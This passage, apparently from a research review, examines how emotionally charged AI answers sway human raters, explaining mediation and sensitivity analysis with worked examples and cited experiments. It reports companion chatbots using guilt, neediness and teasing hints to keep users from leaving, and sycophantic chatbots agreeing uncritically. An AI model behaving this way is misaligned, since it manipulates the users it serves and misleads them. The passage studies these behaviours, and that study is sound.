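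In the second study, 198 other people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly. The objective persona's estimated advantage over the baseline was 0.03 points on a 0-to-5 scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). An AI model graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy to reveal much difference.

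The cause of the lower ratings in the discussions is unclear. The objective persona disagreed more and probably also sounded cooler. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they didn't vary agreement and conversational style separately, so people may have disliked the disagreement itself, the persona's tone, or both. Naveed and Fain also didn't ask people how they felt during the discussions, so even an effect of tone alone might have had nothing to do with feelings.

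It is hard to make a chatbot more sycophantic with a single instruction without also changing its tone. In one of the experiments by Rehani and colleagues, readers rated the more sycophantic chatbots 2.17 standard deviations higher on uncritical agreement, 1.85 higher on obsequiousness, and 0.46 higher on excitement. A difference in approval between such chatbots could come from any of the three. To separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, a researcher would need at least four chatbots, one for each combination of agreeing or disagreeing in a warm or neutral tone. Cheng and colleagues used a similar design when they varied the tone of affirming and disapproving replies.

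### Adjusting votes instead of rewriting texts

A company with enough votes on ordinary outputs can study tone without rewriting any of them. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced Sentiment Control, which estimates how an answer's tone relates to those votes. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

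The method extends one that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had used for length and formatting. It adds the features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (coefficient × difference in feature)

A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tend to win, after controlling for which models wrote them and how they differ in the other features.

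| Feature | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient with tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

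Voters favored positive answers over neutral ones, but the coefficients for tone are small next to the one for length. One unit of the very positive feature would raise an even chance of winning to 50.7%, while one unit of length would raise it to 55.9%. (Moving from neutral to very positive changes two features, so its full effect is somewhat larger than the first figure suggests.)

The differences look much larger in the raw win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures don't account for which model wrote each answer or how long it was, so they would also be high if stronger models happened to be more cheerful. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues attribute to users who ask for insults with requests like "Roast me".

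The last column of the table shows how much the estimated effect of tone depends on what else the regression includes. The coefficient for a very positive tone is 0.0419 without length and formatting, and about a third lower with them, so those features explain some of the apparent effect of tone. Unmeasured features could account for some of the rest. Chen, Chiang and colleagues warn of this, and give the example that positive answers may simply be better. The regression controls for the average strength of each language model, but not for the quality of a particular answer. If a model sounds cheerful when it has solved the problem and apologetic when it hasn't, voters who care only about the solution will seem to reward cheerfulness.

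An advantage of Sentiment Control is that its voters asked their own questions and judged real model answers. It is useful for finding which features are worth testing in an experiment. But it can't replace comparing an answer with a plain version of it, and Li and colleagues propose randomized trials as the next step.

### Why the results differ

The clearest reason the results differ is that the studies measured different outcomes, so the findings don't conflict. In the study of fallacies, the same rewrites hardly changed how convincing people found the arguments but made people worse at naming the flaws. In the political conversations, facts changed people's attitudes, while validation changed how much they enjoyed the conversation. For a rater who scores the soundness of advice, naming flaws is probably closer to the job than enjoying a conversation, though neither is the same as giving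 a score.

The task also matters. Emotion seemed to help in parliamentary debates and hurt in arguments about factual claims, where readers presumably wanted evidence. This pattern is plausible, though the rewrites may have contributed to it, as when they dropped the evidence about sharks. A contract review combines both kinds of task, since its closing date can be checked and its recommendation depends on judgment.

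Opposite effects can also cancel out when a study combines all emotions. Chen and Eger measured only how strongly an argument moved people emotionally, so an argument that gained from one reader's sympathy and lost from another's anger could appear unaffected by emotion. Results for praise are an especially poor guide to alarm, because people may notice flattery and discount it, but may have less time to notice that they are being swayed when they feel rushed.

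Whether the praise is for the rater herself also seems to matter. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no overall preference for flattery of an imaginary user, but in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a chatbot about their own conflicts gave higher ratings to the one that took their side. Similarly, people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* who preferred the sycophantic AI said that it made them feel understood, which a rater is less likely to feel when reading an answer to somebody else. However, the chatbots that took people's side also differed in substance from those that didn't, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to change only the flattery. Either the substance of the answers or the target of the praise could explain the contrasting results.

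A researcher could test whether flattery affects the people who asked the questions differently from strangers by showing both groups the same flattering and plain answers. The same comparison would be useful for urgency, because raters of the contract review are reading about someone else's deadline. A client whose own money is at stake might feel much more than 1.2 extra points of urgency.

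## Estimating how much of the effect passes through the rater's state

Suppose the researcher has 136 raters for each version of the contract review, and has asked them all how urgent the matter feels. Comparing average scores gives her the total effect of 6.8 points. To find out how much of it passes through urgency she can use *mediation analysis*, a method for splitting a total effect into indirect and direct parts. The standard form uses two regressions:

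urgency = constant + *a* × version + error

verdict = constant + *c* × version + *b* × urgency + error

Version is 1 for the charged text and 0 for the plain one. The number *a* is how much the charged version raises urgency, which is 1.2 points. The slope *b* compares raters who read the same version, and is how much higher the verdict is for each extra point of urgency, which is 4. The number *c* is the gap between versions among raters who feel equally hurried, which is 2. The split is then:

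indirect effect = *a* × *b* = 1.2 × 4 = 4.8

direct effect = *c* = 2

The product is zero if either link, from wording to urgency or from urgency to verdict, is missing. Rramani, Gerhardt and colleagues found a case where the second kind of link, from feeling to choice, seemed to be missing in *Do Disadvantageous Social Contexts Influence Food Choice?* (2020). They made people feel worse by giving them an unfair share of some money, leaving them out of a ball game or ranking them last in a reaction-time test, but this did not detectably change how people then chose between tasty and healthy food. The feelings alone were a poor guide to the choices, though the three experiments had only 35 to 81 participants each and could have missed a small effect.

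Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularized this method in 1986 and told researchers to check first that the total effect differs from zero. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that this step is unnecessary, because indirect and direct effects with opposite signs can cancel out.

### Verdicts that nobody can observe

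The regressions compare different raters. The effects themselves concern what would happen to the same rater under different conditions, so their definitions need some notation. Let M(1) be the urgency a rater would feel after the charged version and M(0) the urgency she would feel after the plain one. Let Y(*t*, *m*) be the verdict she would give if she read version *t* and felt urgency *m*. Then:

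indirect effect = average of [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

direct effect = average of [Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The indirect effect keeps the text the same and changes only the feeling, while the direct effect keeps the feeling the same and changes only the text. The two add up to Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), which is the total effect. Here are the average verdicts in the contract example, in points above the plain version's ordinary average:

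| | Feels what the plain version would cause | Feels what the charged version would cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the plain version | 0 | 4.8 |
| Reads the charged version | 2 | 6.8 |

The researcher can observe the 0 and the 6.8 but never the 2 or the 4.8, because nobody reads the charged version while feeling exactly what the plain one would have made them feel. Imai and colleagues note that some statisticians are uncomfortable with such quantities, while others think they are important for science and policy. The researcher can estimate them only by assuming something about how raters who feel different levels of urgency resemble each other.

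### Randomizing the version does not randomize the state

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto call their version of this assumption *sequential ignorability*, and prove that it is enough to estimate both effects. In symbols, it has two lines:

{Y(*t*′, *m*), M(*t*)} ⊥ T | X

Y(*t*′, *m*) ⊥ M(*t*) | T, X

T is the version a rater reads, X is what the researcher recorded about her beforehand, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The top line requires that the version a rater gets be independent of how she would react to either version. Random assignment guarantees this.

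The last line requires that, among similar raters who read the same version, the urgency a rater feels is statistically independent of the scores she would give at any fixed level of urgency. In effect, urgency must vary between these raters as if it were randomly assigned.

The researcher randomized the text but not the feeling. One rater feels hurried by "then the door slams shut" and another does not, perhaps because they differ in temperament, experience of contracts or trust in AI assistants. Any of these differences could also affect the score. So although the 1.2 comes from a randomized experiment, the 4 comes from comparing people who differ in unknown ways.

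The assumption also fails if the wording changes something else that affects both urgency and the verdict. Suppose the dramatic version makes the assistant seem more confident, and this makes raters both feel more hurried and give higher scores. Asking raters how confident the assistant seemed doesn't solve the problem without a further assumption, such as that the direct effect of the wording is the same at every level of urgency.

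### A trait that raises both urgency and scores

Suppose some raters are keener on deals than others. Keenness has a variance of 1, and each extra point of it adds 0.75 points to felt urgency and 6 points to the verdict, whichever version the rater reads. The researcher hasn't measured it. Raters who feel more urgency now tend to be keener, so the slope includes part of the effect of keenness:

slope = 4 + (0.75 × 6 × 1) ÷ 1.5² = 4 + 2 = 6

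Her estimate of the indirect effect is 1.2 × 6 = 7.2 points, which is more than the total effect of 6.8. Her estimate of the direct effect is then 6.8 − 7.2 = −0.4, and she might conclude that dramatic wording slightly lowers scores once urgency is accounted for, when it actually raises them by 2 points.

The estimate of the total effect is still correct, since random assignment makes raters of the two versions equally keen on average. Adding raters wouldn't correct the estimate of the indirect effect. An indirect effect estimated at more than 100% of the total isn't a reliable warning sign, because the direct effect really can be negative.

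If the researcher had asked raters beforehand how they feel about deals, she could have added their answers to both regressions, and the slope would have returned to 4 if the answers measured that trait well. But she can only do this for traits she thinks of. Some traits bias the estimate downward instead. If nervous raters felt more urgency but gave lower scores, by the same amounts as above, the slope would be 4 − 2 = 2 and the estimated indirect effect would be 2.4.

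### Errors in the reported feeling

Careless or ambiguous answers about urgency shrink the estimated indirect effect. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences between them. If the urgency question has a reliability of 0.6, the estimated slope falls from 4 to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Random errors don't bias the 1.2-point difference between versions, so the estimated indirect effect is 1.2 × 2.4 = 2.88 points. The regression assigns the other 3.92 points to the direct effect, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that most of the influence has nothing to do with urgency.

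By the usual formula, the average of two equally good questions would have a reliability of (2 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 0.75, which would raise the estimate to 3.6 points. With three questions, the estimate would be about 3.9 points. If she has a good estimate of the reliability, she can also divide the slope by it.

The errors from noise and a hidden trait can partly cancel. If keenness raised the slope to 6 and noise then cut it to 3.6, the estimated indirect effect would be 4.32 points, which is close to the true value only by chance.

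The arrow can also run backward, from the verdict to the reported feeling. Suppose urgency has no effect on scores at all, and the whole 6.8 points come from the assistant's apparent confidence. Raters report their urgency after scoring, and each extra point they gave raises the urgency they report by 0.0225 points, perhaps because they want their answers to be consistent. Two raters whose scores differ by 20 points would then differ by less than half a point in reported urgency on that account. It is enough to produce the familiar slope:

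slope = 0.0225 × 20² ÷ 1.5² = 4

If reported urgency also differs by 1.2 points between versions, the researcher will calculate an indirect effect of 4.8 points when the true one is zero. The data would look the same as in the original example. Asking the rater about urgency before her verdict prevents the recorded score from affecting the urgency she reports, though it has the drawbacks described earlier. It doesn't help if she made up her mind halfway through the text and feels hurried because she already wants to sign.

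### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

The researcher can't rule out hidden traits, but she can work out how strong one would have to be to change her conclusion. This is *sensitivity analysis*. The version that Imai, Keele and Yamamoto developed uses the correlation *ρ* between the errors in the two regressions. A trait such as keenness makes a rater's urgency and her verdict both higher than the regressions would predict, so it makes *ρ* positive. Sequential ignorability implies that *ρ* is zero. For any other value,

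indirect effect = (*a* × *s*ᵥ ÷ *s*ᵤ) × [*r* − *ρ* × √((1 − *r*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²))]

Within a version, verdicts have a standard deviation *s*ᵥ of 20, urgency has a standard deviation *s*ᵤ of 1.5, and *r* is the correlation between the two. With a slope of 4, *r* = 4 × 1.5 ÷ 20 = 0.30. The indirect effect is zero when the error correlation *ρ* equals *r*.

| Assumed error correlation (*ρ*) | Indirect effect, in points |
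|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.3 |
| 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −1.9 |

A correlation of 0.30 is easier to judge by asking how strong an unmeasured trait would have to be to produce it. The trait could, for example, explain 30% of the variation in urgency left over after accounting for the version, and 30% of the leftover variation in verdicts. (*ρ*² equals the product of the two shares, so 18% of one and 50% of the other would also produce it.) That would be a strong trait. If years of experience with contracts, which the researcher measured, explain only 3% of each, she might reasonably doubt that she has overlooked a trait that explains ten times as much.

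She has to make that judgment from outside knowledge. Imai and colleagues prove that when only the version is randomized, every value of *ρ* between −1 and 1 fits the data equally well, and the indirect effect could be any number. In the keenness example, *ρ* is about 0.17, and putting that value into the formula with the inflated slope of 6 gives back exactly 4.8, but only someone who already knew about keenness would know to use 0.17.

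Sometimes the likely direction of the bias is enough to judge an estimate. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto reanalyzed an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order report made students less tolerant of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and nearly all of this (0.51) seemed to pass through how much they valued public order. Political ideology was the obvious hidden trait that could bias this estimate. Conservatives tend to care more about public order and, in some cases, to be more sympathetic to the Klan. That would make *ρ* positive, and the true indirect effect would then be even more negative than the estimate. The indirect effect would change sign only if *ρ* were below −0.68.

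This analysis covers only traits that raters had before reading the text. It doesn't cover other effects of the wording, such as apparent confidence, or correct for noisy answers.

Diehl, Revers and colleagues (2025) report such a result candidly in *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*. Members of their team disagreed about why German students were more willing to restrict conservative speakers than progressive ones. Some expected plain political bias, while others expected concern about harm to vulnerable groups. In an experiment with 1,233 students, perceived harm accounted for between 49% and 66% of the difference, depending on the restriction, partly supporting both explanations. Diehl and colleagues acknowledge that the link from perceived harm to wanting a restriction is purely observational, even though the statements were randomized. They controlled for students' political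 views, which could affect both, and their sensitivity analysis suggested that hidden traits were unlikely to explain the result.

### Interactions, choices and intervals

Multiplying *a* by *b* assumes that a point of urgency changes the verdict by the same amount in both versions. The researcher can check this by adding a *version × urgency* term to the verdict regression. Suppose an extra point of urgency added 4 points to the verdict among readers of the plain version and 5 among readers of the charged one. The indirect effect would then be 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 or 1.2 × 5 = 6, depending on which version's figure is used. With the total still at 6.8, the matching direct effects would be 2 and 0.8. A company that worries about the dramatic answers its AI already writes should probably use the 6, because scores of the charged text would fall by that much if its readers felt only as much urgency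 as the plain text would cause.

The product rule also fails when the verdict is a choice. In a model of log-odds, an extra 0.5 raises a 50% chance of preferring an answer to 62%, but a 95% chance to only 97%, so the same slope changes the probability by different amounts for different raters. *mediation*, by Tingley, Yamamoto and colleagues, describes free software that handles this by using the fitted models to predict each person's chance of choosing an answer under each combination of version and feeling, then averaging the differences.

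Most researchers estimate the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. The computer draws a new sample of raters from the original one, allowing repeats, then fits both regressions again and multiplies the two estimates. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the products form the interval. This works better than a simple margin of error because the product of two estimates often has a lopsided distribution. If each rater scored several outputs, the computer should draw raters along with all their scores rather than draw scores individually.

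With 136 raters per version, and estimates that came out exactly right, the approximate 95% intervals for the contract example would be:

| Effect | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 6.8 | 2.0 to 11.6 |
| Indirect | 4.8 | 2.5 to 7.1 |
| Direct | 2 | −2.9 to 6.9 |

The estimate of the indirect effect has the narrowest interval but depends on the most assumptions. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which raters took part, so an unmeasured trait could put the true value well outside it.

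### Negative feelings and immigration news

The same pattern appears in an experiment by Ted Brader, Nicholas Valentino and Elizabeth Suhay, *What triggers public opposition to immigration?* (2008). Participants read a news story about an immigrant who was either white or Latino. The threatening version of the story emphasized the economic costs of immigration (Imai, Keele and colleagues, *Causal Mechanisms*, 2013). Brader and colleagues suspected that a threatening story about a Latino immigrant would make people anxious, and that the anxiety would increase opposition to immigration.

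Tingley and colleagues reanalyzed the data from 265 participants. The outcome was whether people agreed to send their member of Congress a message about immigration. The threatening story about a Latino immigrant raised the share who agreed by an estimated 9.7 percentage points, of which 8.5 passed through negative feeling. The bootstrap interval was 4.0 to 13.3 points for the effect through negative feeling and −0.9 to 22.7 for the total effect, so only the first interval excludes zero.

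Feelings explained an estimated 88% of the effect, but the interval for that share runs from −63% to 357% because the calculation divides by a total effect that could be close to zero. A researcher should therefore report the indirect effect in points and treat the percentage as a rough description at best. Tingley and colleagues also tested whether feelings mattered more after the threatening story and found no significant difference.

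The slope from feeling to action is again the weak point. The reanalysis adjusted for age, education, gender and income, but not for people's views on immigration before they read the story. Someone who already opposed immigration might well feel worse while reading and be more willing to write to Congress. It is also somewhat unclear which feeling was measured. The software guide describes it as anxiety, but the data description in *Package 'mediation'* describes it as negative feeling during the experiment and lists anxiety about immigration as a separate question.

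Finally, the stories differed in content. A story about economic costs gives the reader a reason to write to Congress as well as something to feel bad about. The experiment is good evidence that a text can change feelings and actions together, but it doesn't separate the effect of emotional wording from that of substance, as comparing charged and plain versions of the same story would.

### Anger, disgust and moral dilemmas

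*How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* (Horne and Powell, 2016) came closer to doing that. People are less willing to approve of killing one person to save others when they must do it with their own hands than when they can press a switch. A popular explanation is that the hands-on version provokes a stronger emotional reaction, but the hands-on dilemmas in a widely used set were also more violent and graphic, with severed heads and smothered babies. Horne and Powell revised eight pairs so that the versions matched more closely. In one pair, an astronaut has to die to stop a fire on a space station, and the reader either pushes him back into a module or presses a switch that seals him in.

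The final analysis included 616 people, each of whom read one dilemma. They rated their emotions before and after reading, and only then rated how appropriate the action was on a six-point scale. Appropriateness ratings averaged 0.77 points lower for the hands-on versions.

Horne and Powell tested whether anger and disgust explained the gap. The indirect effect was −0.0295 points (95% interval: −0.0846 to −0.0017) and the direct effect was −0.7150 (−1.004 to −0.4258). These feelings therefore accounted for about 4% of the total effect, although the indirect effect was statistically significant. Noisy answers would have made the estimate too small, but even if noise had halved it, the corrected figure would be about 8%.

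Both links were weak. The hands-on versions upset people only slightly more than the others, and anger and disgust had a correlation of just −0.11 with the judgments. Because every dilemma upset people, we can infer little from this result about how they would judge a dilemma that didn't upset them. But the result does show that a text can stir strong feelings, and score differently from another version, without the feelings causing much of the difference.

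### Curiosity, anger and a chatbot's goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines emotional text supplied by an AI system. De Freitas and colleagues found that five popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, often answered a user's goodbye with guilt, neediness or a teasing hint. To test whether such replies keep people talking, they had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and people could then leave or continue the chat.

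All five messages kept people longer. The most effective was the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people sent another 3.60 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. Everyone later rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt just after the chatbot's reply, and De Freitas and colleagues included all four feelings in the same analysis.

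- Anger was a route to more messages and more words for all five manipulative replies, but not to more time spent. Many people seem to have stayed just long enough to object.
- Curiosity was a route to more messages, words and time after the teasing hint.
- Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain any of the increase.

The finding about enjoyment is the most secure because it doesn't depend on the doubtful slope. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint enjoyed the prospect of continuing about as much as those who received a neutral farewell (56.8 versus 57.7 out of 100 after a long chat, and 57.5 versus 55.9 after a short one). Because the message was randomized, this is good evidence that the hint didn't raise enjoyment on average, so enjoyment is unlikely to be why people stayed. A company that saw only that chats got longer could easily have concluded that users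 were enjoying them more.

The evidence for curiosity is more mixed. The hint raised reported curiosity by 15 to 18 points, but people gave these ratings after they had stayed or left, and someone who has just sent four more messages may infer that she must have been curious. The estimated effect through curiosity was also small, at 0.25 to 0.30 extra messages in the second experiment, while the same hint had added about 3.4 in the first. Something else apparently kept people there. Politeness may be one reason, since many of those who stayed answered courteously while repeating that they had to go, and the questionnaire didn't measure it.

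Curiosity and enjoyment were also hard to tell apart, with a correlation of 0.74. When De Freitas and colleagues analyzed curiosity alone in the second experiment, it was a significant mediator of the increase in word count. When they added enjoyment to the analysis, curiosity was no longer significant. A researcher who asked raters about both urgency and excitement could have the same difficulty separating the two.

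### Five explanations for one effect

Testing one feeling at a time avoids that difficulty but creates a worse one. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih had 1,208 people describe something that had made them angry at work and then discuss it with a chatbot, which tried to help them see the event differently. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed it was a human expert called Emily Carter. In half the conditions, the chatbot also validated their feelings.

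People rated how well the conversation had helped them manage their anger, from 1 to 7. Without validation, "Emily" scored 0.58 points higher than the openly artificial chatbot. Validation raised the AI's score by 0.37 points. Li and Shih then tested five possible explanations for each difference, each in a separate analysis.

| Impression of the partner | Share of the "human" advantage | Share of the benefit of validation |
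|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 145% | 78% |
| Empathy | 102% | 124% |
| Emotional support | 101% | 136% |
| Attachment | 69% | 77% |
| Objectivity | 40% | 37% (not significant) |

Each column adds up to more than 450%, so the impressions can't all be separate causes with effects that large unless unmeasured causes had large opposite effects. More likely, the impressions overlap. A person who liked the conversation probably rated the partner as kind, expert and supportive, and the conversation as helpful, all in the same survey at the end. Any one of these impressions would then appear to explain the effect, and so would many others that Li and Shih didn't ask about.

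A rater of the contract review who likes the charged answer may likewise call it urgent, clear, confident and sound. A researcher who asked only about urgency would then find that urgency explains most of the gap, and one who asked only about clarity would find the same for clarity. At a minimum, the researcher should also measure a rival impression that isn't a feeling, such as how confident the assistant seemed, and report how adding it to the regression changes the estimate for urgency. If the estimate shrinks sharply, she can't tell which impression matters or whether one causes the other. If it barely changes, she has ruled out one rival.

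### Whether the split is worth estimating

John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha made the best-known case against this kind of analysis in 2010. They argued that researchers routinely treat the slope from feeling to outcome as causal when nobody has randomized the feeling, and that the resulting bias often exaggerates the indirect effect. They doubted that experiments on the feeling would easily solve this problem, since a manipulation that changes one feeling usually changes others. They also pointed out that averages conceal differences between people.

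In an extreme version of the contract example, the charged wording raises urgency by 2.4 points in half of the raters, but urgency never affects their scores. The other half don't feel any extra urgency, but each point of it would add 8 points to their scores. The averages are 1.2 and 4, so even a researcher who learned both from perfect experiments and multiplied them would wrongly estimate that urgency adds 4.8 points. The true effect is zero, because no rater both feels the extra urgency and lets it affect their score.

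In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) agree that the usual methods rest on untestable assumptions, and that randomizing both the treatment and the feeling isn't enough to identify the mechanism. But they argue that mechanisms are too important to give up on, and that researchers can state the assumption, calculate how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion, and choose designs that need weaker assumptions. They add that most research depends on some untestable assumption.

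Their reply is more persuasive as a defense of doing the analysis than of the number it produces. Sensitivity analysis shows that an error correlation of 0.30 would reduce the 4.8 points to zero, but the researcher still has to guess whether 0.30 is likely. It also doesn't account for apparent confidence, the rival explanation she should worry about most. She would do best to treat the 4.8 as a hypothesis and test it by changing urgency directly.

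A company needs to know how much of the effect passes through the rater's state to choose a remedy, though it can tell without this that dramatic wording distorts its ratings. A short pause before scoring might remove much of the error if it comes from raters feeling hurried, but would probably do little if they find a dramatic assistant more convincing.

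## Changing the state directly to test the link

The estimate that each point of urgency adds 4 points to the verdict comes from comparing raters who happened to feel different amounts of urgency. A researcher can test this estimate by changing how urgent the matter feels, or how much weight raters give that feeling, and seeing whether the gap in verdicts between the charged and plain versions changes.

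She needs four groups of raters, or *cells*. Two read the plain version and two read the charged one. One group in each pair also gets an intervention, such as a notice that dramatic wording can make a matter feel more urgent than it is. Suppose the notice cuts the effect of urgency on scores from 4 points to 2, which reduces the gap to 4.4. Suppose it also lowers the plain version's average by 3 points, because raters discount some of the ordinary urgency of a real deadline and become warier of the assistant.

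| | Plain version | Charged version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Notice | −3 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

An external-state test would use only the charged column and show a fall of 5.4 points, of which 3 are unrelated to the dramatic wording. The researcher wants the change in the gap, which is 2.4 points. A timer that hurries everyone equally leaves the gap unchanged, so she also needs a different kind of intervention, one that weakens either the effect of the wording on urgency or the effect of urgency on the verdict.

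If the whole gap came from the assistant's apparent confidence, weakening either of these would leave the gap at 6.8. A hidden trait such as keenness on deals can't produce a false result, because the researcher assigns both the version and the notice at random. The test also works when the raters who feel the extra urgency aren't the ones whom urgency sways. The gap wouldn't change in that case, because urgency wasn't contributing to it.

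The next table shows what to expect from four interventions if each halves the link it acts on.

| Intervention | Extra urgency from the charged wording | Gap in scores | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 6.8 | |
| Notice about the wording | 1.2 | 4.4 | Trust in the assistant |
| Delay before the verdict | 0.6 | 4.4 | Memory of the text |
| Instruction to calm down or reinterpret the feeling | 0.6 | 4.4 | Attention to the facts |
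| Instruction to rely on reasons | 1.2 | 4.4 | Care in reading |

When an intervention lowers the feeling itself, the researcher can also estimate the indirect effect. If a delay removes 0.6 of the 1.2 points of extra urgency and shrinks the gap by 2.4 points, each point of urgency accounts for 4 points of the gap, and the estimated indirect effect is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 points. A notice gives only a minimum, because the researcher doesn't know how much of urgency's influence it removed. If the notice also shrinks the gap by 2.4 points, at least that much passed through urgency, provided that raters didn't overcorrect and the notice changed the gap in no other way.

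### Telling raters where the urgency comes from

The classic experiment on attribution has the same crossed design. In *Dissonance and the pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) persuaded 77 male college freshmen to write essays against their own opinions. People who feel free to refuse such a task usually shift their opinions toward the essay. According to the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, they do so because the contradiction makes them uncomfortably tense. Zanna and Cooper gave some students a lot of choice about whether to write and others little. Each student had also taken a pill, supposedly for a separate experiment, and had been told either that it would make them tense, that it would relax them, or that it would have no side effects.

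Among students who expected no side effects, those with more choice changed their opinions more, as usual. This gap almost disappeared among students who could blame their tension on the pill, and it grew among those who thought the pill should have relaxed them. Choice corresponds to the charged wording, and what students were told about the pill corresponds to the notice. With six groups of about 13 students, the sizes of these changes are very uncertain. But the gap moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, which is hard to explain by a general effect of taking a pill. In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Taves changed the arousal itself with real drugs. A mild sedative reduced the change in opinion, and a mild stimulant increased it.

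A notice to raters is a less clean test than the story about the pill, because the students believed that their tension had nothing to do with the essay. A rater who learns that dramatic wording made her feel hurried still knows that the feeling concerns the contract. She has to guess how much of it the real deadline would have caused anyway, and she may discount too little or too much. Losch and Cacioppo (1990), in *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus*, report a criticism that pills remind people of bad experiences and so bias how they interpret their feelings. A notice that calls the wording "pressure" could have a similar effect, so neutral language is better.

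The more serious problem is that the notice may also change how much raters trust the assistant. Suppose it has no effect on how raters use their urgency but stops them from finding the dramatic assistant more confident. The gap then falls by the 2 points of direct effect, to 4.8, and no affordable study could tell 4.8 from 4.4. Readers may distrust emotional language even without a notice. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that such language made people believe claims less, especially false ones.

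The researcher can add a comparison notice that lowers trust without mentioning feelings, such as "This assistant sometimes makes mistakes." If that notice shrinks the gap just as much, she has no evidence about urgency. She should also show the notice after the text and before the verdict, so that raters read both versions normally and the notice can affect only how they interpret their reactions.

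The gap doesn't always move toward zero. If dramatic wording lowered the assistant's credibility by 6 points instead of raising it by 2, the gap would start at 4.8 − 6 = −1.2. Halving the effect of urgency would take it to 2.4 − 6 = −3.6. The gap still changes by 2.4 points, but the two versions' scores end up further apart.

### A delay before the verdict

Feelings often fade within minutes, so a delay should reduce the extra urgency without anyone mentioning it. In *Let me sleep on it*, Grimm and Mengel (2010) tested this with 168 students who played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 10 euros, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, apparently out of anger.

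Half the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire for about ten minutes. The others filled in the questionnaire before deciding. The delay raised acceptance of 1-euro offers from 0% to 66% and of 2-euro offers from 16% to 75%, but didn't significantly change acceptance of higher offers. This resembles the expected pattern for raters, with a large effect where the feeling is strong and little effect elsewhere.

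Each condition had only 42 responders, and not all of them received low offers, so the percentages are based on few decisions. Grimm and Mengel also didn't measure anger. The delay may have worked by giving people time to think, although the questionnaire's topic (favorite colors, intelligence-test problems or social justice) made no significant difference. The effect also isn't dependable. In a large internet experiment by Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), a 24-hour cooling-off period reduced rejections when people played for tickets in a lottery with big prizes, but not when they played for cash.

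A delay is harder to interpret with raters because they have more than one number to remember. After ten minutes, a rater may have forgotten a caveat but still remember that the door slams shut. Forgetting could then widen the gap while fading urgency narrows it, and the two effects could cancel. Letting her reread the charged text might bring the urgency back. It would be better to show the inventory of claims beside the scoring scale in all four cells, though raters with a dry list in front of them may give the wording less weight than they normally would.

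The researcher should give both groups the same filler task and change only its position, as Grimm and Mengel did. As a manipulation check, she should also measure urgency in separate raters at the moment of scoring.

### Calming down

A researcher can ask raters to think about the matter less emotionally, which psychologists call *reappraisal*, instead of waiting for a feeling to fade. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues tested whether this helps people tell true headlines from false ones. They told one group to adopt "a detached and unemotional attitude" and to think about each headline in a way that would make them feel less. They told a second group to behave so that an observer couldn't tell they were feeling anything (*suppression*). A control group received neither instruction.

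Among 1,007 people, the two instructions together did not significantly improve accuracy. Suppression seemed to help slightly when Bago and colleagues analyzed it alone, but they hadn't planned that analysis. They therefore repeated the suppression condition in two studies of about 3,000 people each and found no benefit in either.

This is strong evidence that telling people to hide their feelings doesn't improve their judgment of headlines. It is much weaker evidence about reappraisal, which only 338 people tried. Reappraisal is the better intervention for raters because someone who hides her urgency may still feel just as hurried. Bago and colleagues had no manipulation check, so we don't know whether either instruction changed what people felt. The researchers thought a failure was unlikely because similar instructions had worked in other studies.

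Such instructions also affect attention. Bago and colleagues suggest that asking people to manage their feelings may have distracted them from other clues to the truth. The instructions could also have made people more attentive to those clues, since they told people to read carefully. For the contract, the researcher should give the other groups an instruction of similar length that tells them to read carefully but doesn't mention feelings.

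### Relying on reasons

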